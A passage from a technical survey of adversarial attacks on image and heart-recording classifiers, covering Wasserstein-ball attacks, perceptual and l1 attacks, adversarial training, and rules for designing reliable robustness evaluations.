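$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_{i,z} w_{i,z}\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ is misclassified}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z w_{i,z} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_{i,z} w_{i,z}\, d(x_i, z)^p \le \epsilon^p .$$

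With one misclassified candidate per image, this amounts to sorting the images by how much of the budget each would use and altering those that use the least first, as in the four-image example. An image that would use too much is left unchanged and uses none of the budget. The final distribution has at most $N + 1$ points, so at most one image is split. On a test set of 10,000 images, that split changes accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from choosing which images to alter and finding ways to alter them that use little of the budget.

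The experiments cover 18 models, with $\ell_\infty$ distances and a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The W-PGD means in the first column are averages of the published results for individual models:

| Dataset | W-PGD alone, $p = 2$ | W-PGD candidates with allocation, $p = 2$ | New search with allocation, $p = 2$ | New search with allocation, $p = 1$ |
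|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 models | 45.6 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 models | 23.2 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 models | 35.1 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

At $p = 2$, mean accuracy falls by 9 to 12 points with allocation and by another 4 to 7 with the new search. The first drop has other causes too, because the second column also uses W-PGD runs at four times the budget and bisects between each original and its altered version. Across four older attacks, bisection alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$. Better allocation adds to the benefit of finding candidates that use less budget, because the budget saved on one image can be used on another.

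The new search has no advantage under a per-image limit ($p = \infty$). Each attack only needs a misclassified image within $\epsilon$, so there is no shared budget to allocate and finding a closer image doesn't help. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the new search reduced accuracy to 58.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 55.5%. The same model's accuracy fell to 25.2% at $p = 2$ and 12.9% at $p = 1$.

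Part of that fall comes from larger changes to the images. Sixteen steps of $\epsilon/4$ can move an image $4\epsilon$ from the original, so some pixels may change by up to 32/255, or about 13% of the full range. The published pseudocode also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the code doesn't add one, some of the altered images may be invalid, and the accuracies on valid images would be somewhat higher.

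### When cross-entropy ranks models backwards

Researchers often compare models by their worst-case cross-entropy loss, assuming that a lower loss means higher accuracy under attack. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that the model with the lower loss can have the lower accuracy under attack, even if the attacker solves the optimisation problem perfectly.

A ten-class example shows why. Suppose one model always gives the correct label a probability just above 10% and every other label just below 10%. Its accuracy is 100% and its cross-entropy is about $\log 10 = 2.30$. A second model always gives the correct label just under 50% and one wrong label just over 50%, so its accuracy is 0%, even though its cross-entropy is lower, at about $\log 2 = 0.69$. If no allowed change affects either model's output, an attack leaves all four figures unchanged.

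Under the general theorem, a loss always ranks models by their accuracy under attack only if, for each label, it has one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones. These values may differ between labels, but the gap between them must be the same. Cross-entropy and DLR do not meet this condition. A loss that meets it cannot guide a gradient attack, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

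The theorem shows that reversals are possible, not that they are common. When a ResNet-18 was compared with eight other CIFAR-10 models on the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy loss than the ResNet-18 at every $p$ tested. A second experiment produced reversals for all eight pairs, but it used single images chosen to produce them. An attacker can avoid reversals by using a smooth loss only to find candidates and counting errors when allocating the mass.

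### Training against a shared budget

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* adapts the TRADES training method to the shared budget. TRADES minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus a penalty for changes in the model's output under attack. The new version generates the attacked images with W-PGD at $p = 2$ instead of a per-image attack. It uses ReDLR for the attack but cross-entropy to update the weights, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

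Training handles only a small batch of images at a time, but the budget depends on the whole dataset. Before each batch, the method therefore estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget of $\epsilon \Upsilon_B / \Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity for the batch. Batches with larger gradients get larger budgets. If the weights stayed fixed and the estimate were exact, these budgets would combine to $\epsilon$ over the dataset.

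The experiments fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 models for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after:

| Data used in the original training | Unaltered images | Per-image attack | Shared budget, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, first model | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, second model | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
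| extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, first model | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, second model | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under the shared budget rose by 1 to 10 points for all five models, but their accuracy on unaltered images fell. The three models originally trained on extra data also became less resistant to per-image attacks. Fine-tuning on only the original CIFAR-10 images may have undone some of the benefit of the extra data.

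The larger concern is that the test used 20 steps of W-PGD, nearly the same attack as in training. The two models trained on synthetic images appear to be among those later attacked with the new search. Before fine-tuning, they kept 53.2% and 52.1% accuracy under W-PGD, but about 35% under the new search with allocation. That gap of 17 to 18 points is several times the 4 to 5 points they gained from fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published a test of the fine-tuned models against the stronger attack, so some of the gain could be overfitting to W-PGD, just as Wong and colleagues' MNIST model overfitted to projected Sinkhorn.

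## How should attacks be designed for other threat models?

Most of the lessons from Wasserstein attacks carry over to other threat models that have no simple formula for projection. The one important exception is that an attack that penalises distance can beat one that projects approximately when exact projection isn't feasible. Most of the evidence comes from $\ell_1$ attacks within the pixel range, attacks limited by a learned perceptual distance, and Wasserstein attacks on heart recordings.

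### ℓ1 attacks within the pixel range

The exact projection that strengthened Croce and Hein's $\ell_1$ attacks has a simple form. Let $v_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$ after a gradient step and the same pixel in the original image. Let $r_i$ be how far the pixel can move in that direction before it reaches black or white. The projection keeps the direction of each change and sets its size to

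$$\min\left(\max(|v_i| - \tau,\ 0),\ r_i\right) ,$$

where $\tau \ge 0$ is the smallest number that keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. Sorting finds $\tau$.

The best step for a linear loss moves the pixel values with the largest gradient entries all the way to their minimum or maximum until the budget runs out. At radius 12, this step changes only about 25 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, so an attack with 100 steps would progress slowly. Croce and Hein therefore start by changing a fifth of the values at each step and reduce the number as the search converges.

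The table compares this adaptive attack with SLIDE, an older attack that changes a fixed share of the values at each step. It gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 12, after 100 steps:

| Attack used in training | SLIDE, 0.1% of values | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| $\ell_2$ | 47.0 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 27.1 |
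| $\ell_\infty$ | 41.4 | 29.9 | 19.7 | 24.2 | 64.4 | 13.1 |

For the $\ell_2$-trained model, changing only the share moves the measured accuracy from 32.3% to 65.2%. The best share also differs between models, so tuning it on one model may give a misleading result on another.

The adaptive attack's lead has other causes too, including its exact projection and shrinking radius. It spends 30% of its steps in a ball of radius $3\epsilon$, 30% at $2\epsilon$ and the rest at $\epsilon$. The images with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the smallest ball, which take many steps to reach. They are inside the larger balls, so the search can get near them sooner. A shrinking radius would be easy to try with dual projection, which only needs a different budget $\delta$ in each phase.

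### Attacks limited by a learned distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limit the attacker by LPIPS, one of the learned distances mentioned earlier. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a neural network's normalised internal activations for image $x$, the constraint is

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The allowed set isn't convex, and there is no practical formula for the nearest allowed image. Even the best step is hard to compute. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the best small step points along

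$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g .$$

This favours pixels that affect the loss a lot and the perceptual distance only a little. Suppose two pixels have the same gradient, but changing the second moves $\phi$ ten times as far. A step along the plain gradient changes both equally. The best step of the same perceptual length changes almost only the first pixel and raises the loss about five times as much.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $J^\top J$ has 9.4 million entries, as many as a full transport plan. Instead of inverting it, Laidlaw and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which finds an approximate solution by repeated multiplication. Their first attack takes steps computed this way and then projects approximately, using a variant of Newton's method.

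Their second attack drops the projection during the search and maximises

$$\text{loss}(z, y) - \psi \max\left(0,\ \|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\|_2 - \epsilon\right) .$$

Here $\psi$ is a price on exceeding the limit. The attack searches for a suitable price and projects only at the end.

The penalty attack was much stronger. With the same limit on CIFAR-10, the most resistant classifier kept 26.6% accuracy under the projection attack and 9.8% under the penalty attack. The projection attack therefore missed many adversarial examples inside the allowed set. The gap doesn't measure projection error alone, because the two attacks also take different steps.

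### Whether the limit matches what people see

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their distance, LPIPS, with human judgements, which researchers have not done for Wasserstein attacks. Participants saw an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed a difference ($r = 0.94$).

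A study like this could also set the radius of a Wasserstein attack. Researchers could raise the radius until people notice the changes as often as they notice an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 and then compare classifiers at equal visibility.

However, a correlation between averages is weaker evidence about individual images, and an attacker can exploit the errors of a learned distance. *BiRQA* (2026) reports successful attacks on several learned image-quality measures, including LPIPS. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It warns that people may still see the change even when the value is low.

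Recent papers therefore tend to report several measures. *VIPA* (2026), which describes an attack that projects light onto real scenes, uses four, including one for colour differences and one for structure. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine, because quality measures can give conflicting results for attacked images. Using more measures makes it harder to hide a visible change, but doesn't replace testing on people.

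### Wasserstein attacks on heart recordings

Wang and colleagues adapted the Wasserstein attack to electrocardiograms, where each input is a single row of readings over time. In one dimension, cumulative sums give the distance directly, so the attacker needs no transport plan. They project a recording into the Wasserstein ball by reducing this distance with gradient descent, which they acknowledge may not find the nearest allowed recording.

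Gradient descent from a distant point was slow and could end in a poor place. They therefore first clip the change in each reading to an $\ell_\infty$ limit and then start the Wasserstein projection from there. The second operation can undo the first. Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 0.1, the Wasserstein limit is 0.3, and clipping leaves changes to three readings:

| | Changes | Wasserstein distance |
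|---|---|---|
| After clipping | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 |
| After one descent step of size 0.01 | (0.07, 0.08, −0.11) | 0.26 |
| Nearest point within both limits | (0.077, 0.085, −0.1) | 0.3 |

The descent step breaks the $\ell_\infty$ limit on the third reading and also leaves some of the Wasserstein budget unused.

Negative readings cause another problem, because a recording that contains them is not a distribution of mass. The published projection applies the cumulative-sum formula directly to the readings and has no step that fixes their total. Raising one reading by 0.1 then adds 0.1 to its own cumulative sum and every later one. In a recording with 96 readings, this counts as a distance of 9.6 for the first reading but 0.1 for the last. Requiring the total to stay the same would remove this bias.

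The attacker could have used an exact method, searching over flows between neighbouring readings and projecting the flows onto their $\ell_1$ ball by sorting. This is easier than for images because signed readings can go negative, so a reading cannot run out of mass. A linear minimisation oracle takes one line. It puts the whole budget on the flow with the largest $|g_{i+1} - g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at reading $i$.

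The results suggest that the search often failed. The attack reached 100% success on one dataset, but only 62% and 74% on two others, and its success rate sometimes fell as the Wasserstein limit grew.

Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually beat an $\ell_\infty$ attack at a matched scale, with the $\ell_\infty$ radius set to the largest change to any reading among the Wasserstein examples. The resulting $\ell_\infty$ ball contains all of those examples, so a good $\ell_\infty$ attack would have done at least as well. The comparison therefore shows that the $\ell_\infty$ attack was weak, and is little evidence about which threat model is more dangerous.

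### Design rules

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines already cover much of the ground. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) sums up their main advice as adapting attacks to the defence, using diverse attacks and checking that they have converged. The cases above, together with the Wasserstein attacks on images, support seven more specific rules:

1. Test the projection on a small convex problem with a known answer. When an attack on a neural network fails, the cause could be the projection, the step or a robust model, and a separate test isolates the projection. Wu and colleagues found the error in projected Sinkhorn this way. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because a network's loss is not concave. For a learned distance there may be no exact solver to compare with, but one can still check that the projection leaves allowed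 images unchanged.

2. Measure how much of the budget the final inputs use. The measurement should come from an exact calculation that is separate from the attack, and it should follow any clipping or rounding. Low use suggests a problem, although some attacks deliberately look for the smallest change that works. High use is no guarantee either, since an attacker can spend the whole budget on unimportant pixels. When comparing two attacks, it also helps to match the amounts they actually use. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* does this by rerunning one attack on each image with the other's realised distance as its budget.

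3. Enforce all the limits together, inside the search. The same paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_1$ budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255 on each pixel value. Clipping the finished images to the cap gave success rates of 46.7% and 3.8% for two attacks. Enforcing the cap at every step raised them to 92.2% and 91.9%. The drawback is computation. A joint projection is fast for $\ell_1$ balls, but for transport plans the pixel-range correction needs hundreds of alternations, so an attacker may have to apply it only every few steps.

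4. Match the step's direction and size to the allowed set. One useful check is to take a step on a linear loss, project, and compare the gain with the best possible one. This check has limits, because the best single step may be a poor choice for a long search. Croce and Hein deliberately start with steps that change far more pixels than the linear analysis recommends.

5. If projection takes too much computation, consider a linear minimisation oracle or a penalty. An oracle suits convex sets on which linear problems are easy, such as the set of allowed transport plans. It is less suitable for a learned distance, because the average of two allowed images may lie outside the limit. A penalty works there, but the attacker has to search for the right price and check the final image.

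6. Treat accuracy that stays flat or rises with the radius as a warning. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy under the 2019 attack fell only from 82% to 77% as the radius grew 200-fold, while under their own attack it fell from 76% to 0%. The same logic applies whenever one allowed set contains another. An $\ell_1$ attack on an ImageNet vision transformer succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, although the cap only removes options. A flat curve can be genuine over a narrow range of radii, and a steadily falling curve doesn't rule out a weak attack.

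7. Report the worst result over several different attacks, image by image. Croce and Hein tested one defence whose gradients were misleading. Two gradient-based attacks left it with more than 70% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, left 20.2%. Their combination of four attacks left 16.9%. Adding near-copies of the same attack is less useful, because they tend to fail on the same images.

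Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, take the last rule further. For each image, they record the smallest change found by any attack in a pool, which gives a model's accuracy at every radius. They then build smaller combinations of attacks that nearly match the whole pool's result within a limited number of model evaluations. At the largest of three evaluation budgets, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models for $\ell_1$, 12 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$.

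Reporting the whole curve matters because models can rank differently at different radii. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the standard $\ell_2$ radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences changed rank by at least five places.

Their framework covers only $\ell_0$ (the number of changed values), $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. It also measures attack quality relative to the pool, so a flaw shared by every attack would go unnoticed. A pool of projected Sinkhorn attacks with different values of $\gamma$ could have looked nearly optimal in 2019. For Wasserstein balls, a reasonable pool would include dual projection, Frank–Wolfe and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

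Some attacks have no distance limit. *NatADiff* (2025) describes attacks that alter an image's content without changing the class people see. These attacks have no budget to measure or ball to project onto, so evaluating them depends on people confirming the label.

### Does training need a strong attack?

Adversarial training has to generate new attacked images throughout, so a weaker but faster attack may be good enough. Speed matters even more if developers must retrain when a new kind of attack appears, a problem *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses. An attacked image slightly outside the limit may still be useful for training, although it would be invalid in a test.

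Laidlaw and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained classifiers on a faster version of their penalty attack, which doesn't search for the best penalty weight. It also has no final projection, so its images may exceed the limit, and they consider it unusable for evaluation. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one of these classifiers had 32.5% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if it was classified correctly under all of five other kinds of attack. The best classifier trained on one of those five attacks had 12.3%. But under the full penalty attack, the new classifier's accuracy was 2.4%.

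Croce and Hein found the opposite when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ten-step SLIDE attacks at radius 12. The classifier kept resisting SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under their stronger attack dropped to almost zero. Training on ten steps of their adaptive attack instead gave 59.7% accuracy under several strong attacks. The adaptive attack is hardly slower, since 100 steps on 1,000 images took 27 seconds, compared with about 25 for SLIDE.

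How an attack falls short seems to matter. The faster penalty attack sometimes goes too far, so the classifier still trains on difficult images. SLIDE changes a similar number of pixels every time, and Croce and Hein suspect that the classifier learns to resist only that kind of change. When they made SLIDE change more pixels per step, the collapse disappeared, but final accuracy was only around 50%.

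A fast attack is a reasonable choice for training if it produces varied changes across the allowed set. Developers should also run a stronger attack on a small held-out sample during training, because accuracy under the training attack can stay high even as the model loses robustness.
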